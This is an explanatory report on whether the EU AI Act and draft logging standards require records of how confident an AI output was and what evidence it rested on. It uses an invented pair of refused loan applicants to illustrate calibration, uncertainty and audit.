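# Should AI record-keeping rules capture how confident an output was and what it rested on?

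## What does it mean to record how well founded an AI output is?

AI record-keeping rules are the laws, technical standards and supervisory guidance that make the builders and users of AI systems keep evidence of how those systems work and what they did. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that scores individuals' creditworthiness. Banks, hospitals, trading firms and carmakers also keep records under other rules, many of them older than modern AI. Most of these records cover what went into a system, what came out and when, but they may not show how well founded the output was.

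### Two refused loans

A bank uses an AI system to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. It refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.25. Two people apply on the same morning, the system puts both at 0.31, and the bank refuses both. (The bank, the applicants and all their figures are invented.)

The bank confirmed Applicant A's stated income with the employer, and given the data, the plausible range for A's probability of default is 0.28 to 0.34. Applicant B sent in an incomplete payslip. A language model, an AI that reads and writes text, inferred a monthly income from the legible part, and nobody checked it. The plausible range for B's probability of default is 0.12 to 0.58.

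The set-up is realistic. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks mostly used models built from decision trees. People still make most lending decisions, but according to an annex from the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, banks sometimes automate small retail loans.

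Applicants like B are also common, and more so in some groups than others. Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) used the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to study how well credit scores predict default. They estimated that the noise in the scores, measured by its standard deviation, was 2.2 times higher for minority mortgage applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group or using more advanced machine learning did little to close the gap, because much of the noise came from the credit files themselves, which often held little information.

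According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logging typically covers inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors. If the language model runs in a separate document-reading system and passes on only the income figure, the scoring system's log entries for the bank's two refusals might look like this.

| Log field | Applicant A | Applicant B |
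|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | 09:21:52 |
| Application number | 40117 | 40123 |
| Model version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Monthly income | €2,450 | €2,450 |
| Estimated default probability | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cut-off | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Errors | None | None |

The entries are identical except for the timestamp and the application number. Both record the income in the same field and format, whether it came from a payroll office or a guess.

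### Confidence and evidential basis

The phrase "epistemic status" comes from the study of knowledge, but bloggers did much to bring it into everyday use. The essay *Epistemic disclosure* describes it as a sentence or two at the top of a post saying how the author came to know something, how they checked it and how sure they are. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly mentions the author's confidence and the tests the thesis has passed.

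The epistemic status of an AI output is how well founded it is, and it has two parts. *Confidence* is a number, range or graded phrase saying how likely the output is to be right. The *evidential basis* is the set of inputs, sources and inferences that the output rested on, together with whether anyone verified each of them. The two can vary independently. A language model can attach "95% sure" to an income figure it made up, and a bank can know everything relevant about a self-employed roofer and still have little idea whether the roofer will repay.

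The figure 0.31 is better read as the system's output than as its confidence, which the range expresses. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct and uses "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. On that usage, the bank's ranges express uncertainty, but anyone who knows the cut-off can roughly convert one into the other. Suppose the specific answer is that, with full information, the bank would still put this applicant above 0.25. If each range covers 90% of the probability and belief follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, that answer has a more than 99.9% chance of being right for Applicant A and about a two-in-three chance for Applicant B.

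That does not by itself make the refusal of Applicant B a mistake. *An Information-Geometric Framework for Bayesian Credit Risk Monitoring* (2026) treats a default probability as a summary of what the bank knows, not an objective trait of the borrower. Both estimates of 0.31 can be accurate summaries in that sense. If the bank lent to a hundred people like A and a hundred like B, it should expect about 31 defaults in each group. A lender that cared only about average losses and could not learn more would have no reason to treat the two differently. The wide range matters because the bank can learn more about Applicant B, probably with a phone call, and what it learns could reverse the decision.

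### What more data would remove

Even if the bank learned everything it could about Applicant A and still arrived at 0.31, it would not know whether the applicant would default. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty *aleatoric*. They call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic*, and the usual textbook test is whether more data would remove it. The width of the two ranges is epistemic uncertainty, and the gap between 0.31 and a definite yes or no is aleatoric.

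The textbook test fails in some cases, including Applicant B's. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A model trains only on type 0 cases, whose answers are fair coin flips. A hidden fact settles the answer to every type 1 case but has no influence on the coin flips. No number of additional type 0 cases would help the model answer a type 1 case, but a single type 1 answer would reveal the hidden fact and remove the uncertainty completely. The uncertainty therefore comes from missing knowledge that more of the same data cannot supply. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only a different source of data would remove.

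Young's theorem is about training data, so it applies to the loan case only by analogy, though the analogy is close. The employer could fill in the missing part of a payslip, but data on ten thousand more past loans would not.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification models, points out that measuring additional features can shrink even the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty. If the bank found out that Applicant A's employer was about to close, 0.31 would no longer be the right figure, and some of what had looked like chance would turn out to have been ignorance. A label such as "reducible" is therefore not much use in a record unless it names what would reduce the uncertainty, as "complete payslip missing" does.

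### Calibration

A stated confidence is worth recording only if it means something, and the standard test of that is *calibration*: the match between stated confidence and how often outputs with that confidence prove right. As a formula,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Of all the outputs to which the system attached confidence p, a fraction p should turn out to be correct. For the bank's model, the statement to check is "this person will default", so about 31% of the applicants it places at 0.31 should default if they receive a loan.

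Calibration describes a set of outputs as a whole. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell in advance which answers are right. Similarly, a credit model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to lend to. *CALIBER* (2026), which covers the confidence that language models express in words, therefore separates calibration from whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

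A calibration test also can't distinguish applicant A from applicant B. Both are in the pool of people scored 0.31, and that pool can pass the test even if the bank knows some of them well and others barely at all. The ranges would need a separate test, which is difficult because nobody can observe a person's probability of default, only whether the person paid.

Any such test needs outcome labels, meaning later findings of whether each output was in fact right. Refused applicants do not produce them in the normal course of things: with no loan, there is nothing to default on. Blattner and Nelson partly got round this by looking at how rejected mortgage applicants did on their other debts, such as car loans. (How far anyone can trust the confidence that AI systems state is a large question, which a later section takes up.)

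None of this covers the evidence behind an output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between when to believe an output, which calibration addresses, and why to believe it, which depends on the evidence supporting it. By evidence they mean the training examples that influenced a language model's answer. For a loan decision, the applicant's payslip usually matters more than those examples.

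### Records that people confuse

Four things commonly pass for a record of how well founded an output was.

A *log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of events while a system runs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow for logging throughout their lifetime. A draft international standard on logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines a log by its function of storing information on "AI system events". A log can also include confidence or evidence, and the next section examines whether the law requires it to.

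*Technical documentation* is the file that describes a system's design, testing and expected performance. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which range from the intended purpose and the origin of the training data to the expected accuracy, including accuracy for specific groups of people. A bank could truthfully write there that its scores are less precise for applicants with thin credit files. An examiner could not tell from that statement that Applicant B was one of those applicants.

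The *explanation* goes to the person affected. Article 86 of the Act entitles people to learn the AI system's role in certain decisions about them and "the main elements of the decision taken". Applicant B might receive a letter giving low income relative to the loan as the main reason. The letter would accurately describe how the model reached 0.31, but it would not indicate that the income was a guess.

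Finally, a *confidence figure* can appear on a user's screen. In the experiment behind *Learning to Trust* (2026), people watched a one-second animation of moving dots and then saw an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, next to a score between 0 and 100%. A loan officer could have a similar display. The figure may well influence the officer's decision, but it disappears when the officer closes the window unless someone has arranged to store it.

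All four can be divided into *output-level records*, which cover one output or decision, and *system-level records*, which cover performance over many. Technical documentation is a system-level record, while Applicant B's log entry and refusal letter are output-level records. Calibration is a system-level result, but an auditor has to compute it from output-level records matched with outcome labels, so a bank that never stores its ranges cannot later check whether they were well calibrated.

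A fuller output-level record for the two applicants could add these fields to the log.

| Added field | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible range | 0.28 to 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.58 |
| Range crosses the 0.25 cut-off | No | Yes |
| Source of income figure | Employer's confirmation | Language model's inference from an incomplete payslip |
| Income verified | Yes | No |
| What would narrow the range | Nothing obvious | Complete payslip, or a call to the employer |

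*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) sets out one such format, a template for recording single decisions. It has one field for overall confidence, between 0 and 1, and others that break that figure down by component. The weak income figure could then appear as a separate low score.

A record can be complete and still be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) sets two conditions for a sufficient record of a decision: the record must be true, and someone using only the record and the material it cites must be able to explain the decision, see its limits, reconstruct it and challenge it. Brandes built automatic checks for such records and found that a false record passes all of them. For example, if a clerk types "Yes" beside "Income verified" for Applicant B without verifying the income, the entry is still well formed, and someone would have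 to look outside the record to discover that it is false.

### Who audits

That someone is an auditor, which here means anyone who examines records against set criteria. ISO/IEC sort audits by who carries them out. An organisation's own staff, or people acting for it, conduct first-party audits. Customers and others with an interest in the organisation conduct second-party audits, and independent bodies, including government agencies, conduct third-party audits. For the bank, the auditor could be its internal audit team, an investor buying a bundle of its loans, an outside firm, or an examiner from the banking supervisor.

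Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations seldom publish the results. The paper also distinguishes auditability from explainability. A system is auditable if others can evaluate it independently against set standards, even when its inner workings are hard to follow. An examiner could therefore check where Applicant B's income figure came from without understanding how the bank's model works, provided that the bank had recorded the source.

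## Does the EU AI Act require confidence or evidence to be logged?

The AI Act does not expressly require logging how confident a system was in an output. It expressly requires logging some of the evidence behind an output, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a watchlist. For other high-risk systems, including credit scoring, whether confidence or evidence must be logged depends on how one reads a general clause about "events". No court has had reason to interpret that clause, since it does not apply to any system until December 2027.

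### Article 12 and its one detailed list

Article 12 is a rule about design. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", and the logging must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it (made an unplanned change that affects its legal compliance or its intended purpose);
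- post-market monitoring, meaning the provider's own tracking of the system once it is on the market or in use;
- monitoring by the deployer.

The Act does not define "event". An output presumably counts as one, but Article 12 does not specify which properties of an output, such as confidence, the log should include. The only general standard is a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

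The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. The text published by the European Commission requires the log to include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item refers to Article 14(5), which generally bars deployers from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

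Much of this list concerns the evidence behind an output. It covers what the system compared with what and who checked the result, but not what the checkers found.

The mandatory fields do not include the match score. A face recognition system typically gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The mandatory fields therefore do not show whether a match barely passed the threshold or passed it easily. The similarity score is the closest thing such a system produces to confidence in the sense used here, although it is not a probability of being right, and storing it would add almost no burden.

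### The duties around Article 12

Other articles cover keeping the logs, describing the system, overseeing it and explaining its decisions. Some concern single outputs and others the whole system.

| Provision | Main duty | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control | Single outputs, if the log covers them |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider writes technical documentation | The system |
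| Article 13 | The provider supplies instructions that help deployers interpret outputs and logs | The system, with the aim of helping people read single outputs |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system and override it | Single outputs, but with no general duty to record them |
| Article 15 | The system is suitably accurate, and the provider declares its accuracy | The system |
| Articles 21 and 74 | Authorities get access to documentation and logs | Both, as far as the records exist |
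| Article 72 | The provider monitors performance after release | The system, partly using data about single outputs |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the person affected | Single decisions |

None of these provisions mentions the confidence of a single output.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They cover logs that the system generates automatically, so if the system never logs a confidence figure, there is none to keep. Six months is also short for lending, because a borrower may default years after the decision. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would often have nothing to compare with the outcome. Both articles do require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may well be longer for credit. They also require financial institutions to keep the logs as part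 of the records they already hold under EU financial services law.

Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Like the group figures in Annex IV, these levels are averages and do not describe any single decision.

Articles 13 and 14 come closest to covering confidence in individual outputs. Deployers must be able to interpret what the system produces, and the people overseeing it must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's answer. Displaying a confidence figure is an obvious way to help with all of this, and for some systems it may be hard to comply without one. But these duties are meant to help the person at the screen, and a provider could meet them with a figure that nobody stores. Article 13 also requires instructions on collecting,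 storing and interpreting logs where relevant, but it does not expand what the logs must contain.

Access rights have the same limit. Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request for logs under the provider's control, and Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. For a regulated bank's credit scoring, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, gave the EU's AI Office further powers over certain systems built on general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, the Office can order a company to retain data and documents that the Office needs to assess compliance. Even this power only preserves records, and it does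 not cover systems that banks themselves provide if their financial supervisor oversees those systems.

### Could the three purposes require it anyway?

EU courts interpret legislation by its purpose as well as its wording. One can therefore argue that if a provider or deployer can't achieve one of Article 12's three purposes without a record of how confident an output was, the system must be able to log it. The strength of this argument depends on which purpose is at issue.

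Suppose a payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, and a bank's document reader starts guessing the incomes of a fifth of all applicants. The scores still look normal, and if the log contains only the income figures, it will not show that the system is now refusing people based on guesses. This may put fundamental rights at risk, so there is a good case for logging something about it. The bank needs a field showing whether each income was stated, confirmed or inferred, which makes the argument from risk stronger for logging evidential basis than for logging confidence. A provider could still reply that sampling application files would expose the problem without any extra log field.

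Whether post-market monitoring requires a provider to log the model's ranges depends largely on what the provider has declared about accuracy. Article 72 requires it to collect performance data so that it can evaluate continuing compliance, including with the accuracy duties in Article 15. If it declared how often the model ranks a person who later defaults above a person who later repays, it can check this with the logged scores and the eventual outcomes, without logging ranges. If it declared that the model is more accurate when its range is narrow, it needs to log the ranges to check that claim.

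Deployer monitoring works in much the same way, because Article 26(5) ties it to the provider's instructions. If the instructions require the bank to send every case to a loan officer when the plausible range crosses the cut-off, an auditor can't test whether staff complied unless the range, or at least a flag, was recorded. If the instructions don't mention ranges, the deployer doesn't need to record them for this purpose. Article 26(5) is an even weaker basis for requiring such records from banks, because it treats a financial institution as having met the monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in financial services law. The section on banking covers what those rules require.

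The main reply is that the legislators listed fields when they wanted them. Their list for biometric identification omits the confidence score, even though one is readily available. On this view, it would be strange for a vaguer clause to require more of a credit model than the detailed clause requires of a police camera. The penalties also support this reading, because courts tend to be reluctant to punish someone for omitting a field that the law never mentioned. For a large company, fines for failing to meet provider duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

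The biometric list sets out what must be logged "at a minimum", and it adds to the general clause without replacing it. Its omission of a confidence score therefore shows that the legislators did not make logging one compulsory in every case, but leaves open whether some purposes could require it.

The argument from purpose has a more awkward problem. Article 12 covers events "relevant for" the three purposes, a lower bar than "necessary". Almost anything about an output could be relevant to monitoring it, including the temperature of the processor. The requirement needs some limit, and the text does not offer one that clearly includes confidence but excludes other technical details.

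Article 12 seems best read as saying that a system should be able to log confidence if its declared accuracy, instructions or oversight arrangements depend on it, because otherwise nobody can monitor whether those things are working. If nothing depends on confidence, Article 12 probably does not require logging it. Oddly, this means that a careful provider that calculates ranges and tells its customers to use them takes on an extra logging duty, while a provider that never calculates them avoids it.

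### Uncertainty estimates as a way to comply

Valdenegro-Toro, an AI researcher, and Stoykova, a legal scholar, want confidence estimates to become a standard part of compliance. In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), they suggest a use for these estimates under each requirement for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. For Article 12, they propose that prediction confidence "should be logged for human evaluation".

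One method they describe is an ensemble. The developer trains the same model several times from different random starting points, typically five, and gives all the versions the same case. For M versions and an input x, the combined prediction and its variance are

μ(x) = (1/M) Σ model_i(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ [model_i(x) − μ(x)]²

Suppose five versions of the bank's model put an applicant's default probability at 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 0.026. A larger standard deviation would mean the versions disagreed more, a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one model but runs it perhaps 10 to 50 times on each case, randomly switching off parts of it each time.

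A provider could set a confidence threshold as part of risk management (Article 9) and investigate the outputs that fall below it. Low confidence could also point to gaps or bad labels in training data, which Article 10 covers. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova recommend reporting calibration plots in the technical documentation. They also see confidence as a stand-in for accuracy on individual cases, since overall accuracy can hide much worse results for some groups, as in face recognition, which has been less accurate for people with darker skin.

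The paper also matches uncertainty estimates to several items in Annex IV, including the measures that help deployers interpret outputs. (The paper lists most of these under point 1 of the annex, but they are under point 2 in the adopted Act.) But documenting that a model can produce uncertainty estimates doesn't preserve the estimate for any particular output.

These arguments make a good case that confidence estimates would be useful for compliance, but they don't establish that Article 12 already requires them. The proposal's "should" is a recommendation. The paper also concedes that the estimates are not guaranteed to be reliable, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong output, especially when new cases differ from its training data. Logging them could therefore give an auditor false reassurance.

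The "dilemma" in the title concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Models with systemic risk carry extra duties, including adversarial testing. Methods for estimating uncertainty can add to the computation. If training one model takes 3 × 10^24 operations, training an ensemble of five such models takes 1.5 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. A developer could therefore face heavier regulation for adding a feature meant to reduce risk, or leave the feature out to avoid that regulation. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether the count should exclude computation used to estimate uncertainty.

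The dilemma is real but matters mainly for models just below the threshold, since the developer of a model already above it gains nothing by leaving the estimates out. The threshold also applies to computation used in training, whereas most of the extra computation in Monte Carlo dropout happens later, each time someone uses the model. Recital 111 of the Act describes the relevant computation as that used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", so a developer could argue that repeating a training run only to measure uncertainty does not count. The dilemma does not arise for a bank's credit model built from decision trees, because training it five times would not bring it anywhere near 10^25 operations.

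### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes credit scoring, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring that denies people a loan as an example of high-risk use.

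The wording of Articles 12 to 15, 19, 21, 26, 74 and 86 and Annex IV did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mostly gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates, but the description also fits logging, because the legislators reopened the Act without changing whether confidence must be logged.

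The amendments do affect some neighbouring provisions. Smaller companies can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Article 72 originally called for a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, but now the Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend that providers collect confidence data, but it would not bind them as the original template would have.

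People refused credit probably cannot use the Act's right to an explanation until December 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which contains that right and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

Commission guidelines could settle much of this question. Under the amended Article 96, the Commission must write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the logging requirement and the deployer's duty to keep logs. The Commission's plans for 2026, listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, include guidelines on the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released in May,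 cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was consulting on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which certain deployers must complete before they start using a high-risk system.

Technical standards could also fill in the detail, and the next section discusses a draft European standard on logging. As of October 2026, the only published harmonised standard for the Act covered quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

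### The two refused loans under the Act

Suppose the bank puts its scoring system into service in January 2028 and refuses both applicants that spring. If it developed the system and uses it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The system is high-risk, so it needs logging that meets Article 12.

The two nearly identical log entries would probably be enough. They would let the bank trace each decision to a model version, an input and a score, and later compare the scores with defaults among the people it did lend to. Article 12 does not expressly require the log to include the ranges of 0.28 to 0.34 and 0.12 to 0.58. But if the bank's own instructions told staff to review any case whose range crossed the 0.25 cut-off, the bank would need to record the range, or that it crossed the cut-off, to monitor whether anyone had reviewed Applicant B's case.

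Uncertainty estimates like those Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe might not help. An ensemble of five credit models would receive the same income, €2,450, for both applicants. If their other details also matched, each model would give both applicants the same score, so the spread of scores would be the same too. The doubt about Applicant B's income arose in the document reader. Capturing that doubt would require the document reader to pass on its own uncertainty, or at least a note that it had inferred the figure.

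It is hard to say whether the Act covers the payslip reader. If the reader and the scoring model form one AI system, the payslip is input data for that system, and inferring the income is an event inside it. If they are separate, the scoring system's input is only the figure €2,450, and the reader might not be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and recital 53 gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what a payslip reader does. But guessing a missing income goes beyond transcription. It may also amount to profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or circumstances), which the exemption does not cover. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market.

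Article 25(4) offers a more practical route. If an outside company supplies the reader for use in the scoring system, that company and the scoring system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The bank could use this agreement to obtain a marker for inferred figures, but it would first have to decide that compliance required one.

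Article 26(4) makes deployers responsible for input data that they control, but it requires the data to be "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, not verified. An income figure is relevant to a loan even if a language model made it up, so the article doesn't clearly protect Applicant B.

Applicant B may do better by asking for an explanation under Article 86. The right covers the AI system's role in the decision, and if the reader was part of that system, the system's role included producing the income figure. There is a good argument that a meaningful explanation would have to mention this. The bank could give that explanation only if it still knew where the figure came from, and no article clearly required it to record that.

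This all assumes that the system is new in 2028. Under the amended Article 111, most high-risk systems on the market or in service before these duties start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank had introduced its scoring system in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could refuse both applicants the following spring without having to meet Article 12.

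## What do the technical standards for AI logging ask for?

Article 12 leaves providers to work out which events their systems should be able to log, and technical standards could answer much of that question. Following a standard is voluntary, but providers who follow a harmonised one gain a presumption of conformity, which an authority that found their logs inadequate would have to rebut. Standards work is further along on quality management than on logging. The Act requires providers to have a documented quality management system but doesn't describe one in detail, and a standard called EN 18286 now fills that gap, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*.

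A harmonised logging standard could give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 12, whether or not it required them to record confidence. If it didn't, a provider could omit confidence and keep the presumption. An authority could still argue that one of Article 12's purposes required a record of confidence, but it would be arguing against a provider that had done everything in the standard.

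*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two draft standards for AI logging fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the technical side. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, applies that work to the AI Act and has an annex linking its clauses to the Act's requirements. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a "normative reference", which means that some or all of the international text counts among its own requirements. A mandatory confidence field in either document could therefore apply to every provider that wants the presumption of conformity with the Act.

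### What a log can contain

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 defines logs broadly. They can include inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages, snapshots of the system's state, outside conditions and annotations. An individual entry can have a timestamp, a label for the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, a severity level and a "payload" with the main data, such as input features and output values.

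The payload could hold a confidence figure, and an annotation could hold a note on what the output rested on, such as "Income inferred from incomplete payslip". The draft describes annotations as notes or metadata, added by people or automatically, that can flag anomalies or "provide interpretive context". The severity level could not replace either of these, because it shows how important an event is, and a refusal can matter a great deal to an applicant even when it is well founded.

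The draft also allows for systems with several parts, and lists "decision handoffs" between AI systems as a source of log data. Logging must make it possible to trace one event to another when this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The document reader's guess about Applicant B's income and the scoring system's refusal could therefore be two linked entries.

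But everything on this list is optional, although a later clause does require some of it, such as error messages. The list uses "can", which marks a possibility in ISO standards, while "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The firmer requirements in this part of the draft are about choosing events. Designers must consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria they use. It must also justify the accuracy and precision of any timestamps, but the list of documentation requirements has no item on the accuracy or confidence of outputs.

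Because providers must justify their logging criteria, an auditor can examine the reasons for a gap in the logs. If a bank's logs did not show where income figures came from, the auditor could ask for the criteria and find out whether anyone had considered the risk that incomes were guessed. But a provider with a plausible reason for the omission would probably still satisfy the draft. The draft's introduction acknowledges that logging has costs and can slow a system down and, more fundamentally, that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

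### What triggers an entry

The free sample of the draft stops partway through clause 6. The contents list gives the headings of the later clauses, and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by Germany's electrical engineering association, describes some of those clauses' content. Clause 7 groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The table applies six of these triggers to Applicant B, on the assumption that each heading has its ordinary meaning.

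| Trigger | What someone or something must detect | Would it pick up Applicant B? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier input | A value far from the usual ones | Probably not, since €2,450 is an ordinary income |
| Out-of-domain input | A case unlike those the system was built for | Not in the scoring system, but perhaps in the document reader |
| Model drift | A change in the model's behaviour or data over time | No, because one case is not a trend |
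| Software error | A wrong result or failed operation | Only if the reader treats the missing figure as an error |
| User request outcome | The system's response to a request | Yes, but perhaps without the source of the income |
| Human oversight | A person stepping in | Only if a loan officer intervened |

Some of these triggers come close to requiring an uncertainty estimate, even though none has "uncertainty" in its heading. Take out-of-domain inputs. For a model that sorts cases into classes, one common test flags an input x when the highest probability the model gives to any class falls below a threshold τ:

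max_k p_k(x) < τ

With an ensemble, the developer can instead flag cases where the versions disagree too much, meaning that σ²(x) exceeds a threshold. Either way, the system has to calculate a measure of uncertainty to determine whether to write a log entry.

Other methods don't need an uncertainty estimate. A rule that flags any monthly income above €50,000 will catch some outliers without estimating anything about the output. A test of how far an input lies from the training data measures how unfamiliar the case is, not how likely the output is to be wrong. A bank can also check for model drift by comparing this month's scores with last month's, without knowing how confident the model was in any of them, though that comparison would miss the changed payslip layout in the previous section, where the scores still looked normal. The triggers therefore make uncertainty estimates useful, and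 for some systems hard to avoid, but don't require them.

A system can also calculate an estimate without keeping it. It could compare its uncertainty with the threshold, log "out-of-domain input" and discard the number. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions and flags 50, and 20 of the flagged decisions and 95 of the others turn out to be wrong. An auditor with the flags and the outcome labels could see that the error rate was 40% for flagged decisions and 10% for the rest, so the flag was informative. But if the system had given some decisions a confidence of 80% and others 95%, then discarded those figures, the auditor could not check whether they were calibrated. If the log covered only the 50 flagged decisions, the auditor could not compare the two groups either.

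### Required and recommended information

Clause 8, which is about a page long, covers the content of log entries. The contents list divides it into required and recommended information. VDE reports that logs must include details of errors, such as codes, messages, severity and context, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. They must also include how the system handled an error, including failed operations, retries and "fallback mechanisms".

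VDE's list has no confidence field. It also doesn't separate required items from recommended ones, so the clause may still recommend logging confidence.

The item on fallbacks could help Applicant B. Suppose the document reader cannot find the monthly income on the payslip and uses a language model to infer it. If the developer treats the first step as a failed operation and the second as a fallback, the log should record both, and an auditor could see that the €2,450 came from a fallback. If a single language model reads the whole payslip and fills in the gap as it goes, there may be no failed operation to record, and the log would then not show that the income was just as doubtful.

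According to VDE, clause 9 reserves long-term storage for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. So if no law requires a bank to keep confidence figures, the bank may delete them before it can compare them with outcomes.

These details could have changed since the 2025 draft, on which national standards bodies voted until February 2026. Smith reported that by June the text had reached its final draft, the stage that goes to a confirming vote. It is unclear whether ISO has published the standard. DIN, the German standards institute, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, but an undated entry in the European catalogue StandICT lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. It is not in ISO's list of standards published in June (ISO, 2026) or in its list for July. The catalogue entry for the European version of the ISO/IEC draft gives a publication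 date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the logging duty starts to apply.

### How the European draft selects events

The European draft begins its main clause with the "concept of event", a term the Act leaves undefined. It then links its general requirements to "levels of traceability", which could help clarify the Act's vague standard of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". For example, a high level for credit scoring could mean logging the source of each important input.

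The draft then connects events to the purposes in Article 12, with separate clauses on hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers. According to the introduction, these come with requirements for determining exactly which events to log, which suggests a method more than a fixed list of fields. According to VDE's summary of an earlier version, providers have to identify the appropriate events through risk management. That version also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment.

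Under this approach, what gets logged depends heavily on the provider's list of risks. If the bank has identified "refusing people because of guessed incomes" as a risk, it has a strong reason to log each guess. If nobody at the bank thought of that risk, the guesses may not be logged. The draft does have a clause on "continual reassessment of events to log", so the bank might have to start logging them after a few complaints like Applicant B's.

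The clauses on post-market monitoring and deployers are short, and their headings do not mention confidence. Performance data could include confidence, but nothing in the headings suggests that providers must collect it for every output.

About three pages cover remote biometric identification. The subclause headings follow the Act's list of mandatory fields, and none refers to the match score. The text under "input data" could mention it, but the structure is so close to the Act's that a new mandatory field seems unlikely.

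### Helping people interpret outputs

Confidence may be more likely to appear in the companion standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes "output interpretation support for designated persons", training material for them, and testing for automation bias. A range next to the score would be an obvious way to support a loan officer, but the headings do not specify one, and a written explanation or a list of the main factors might do instead.

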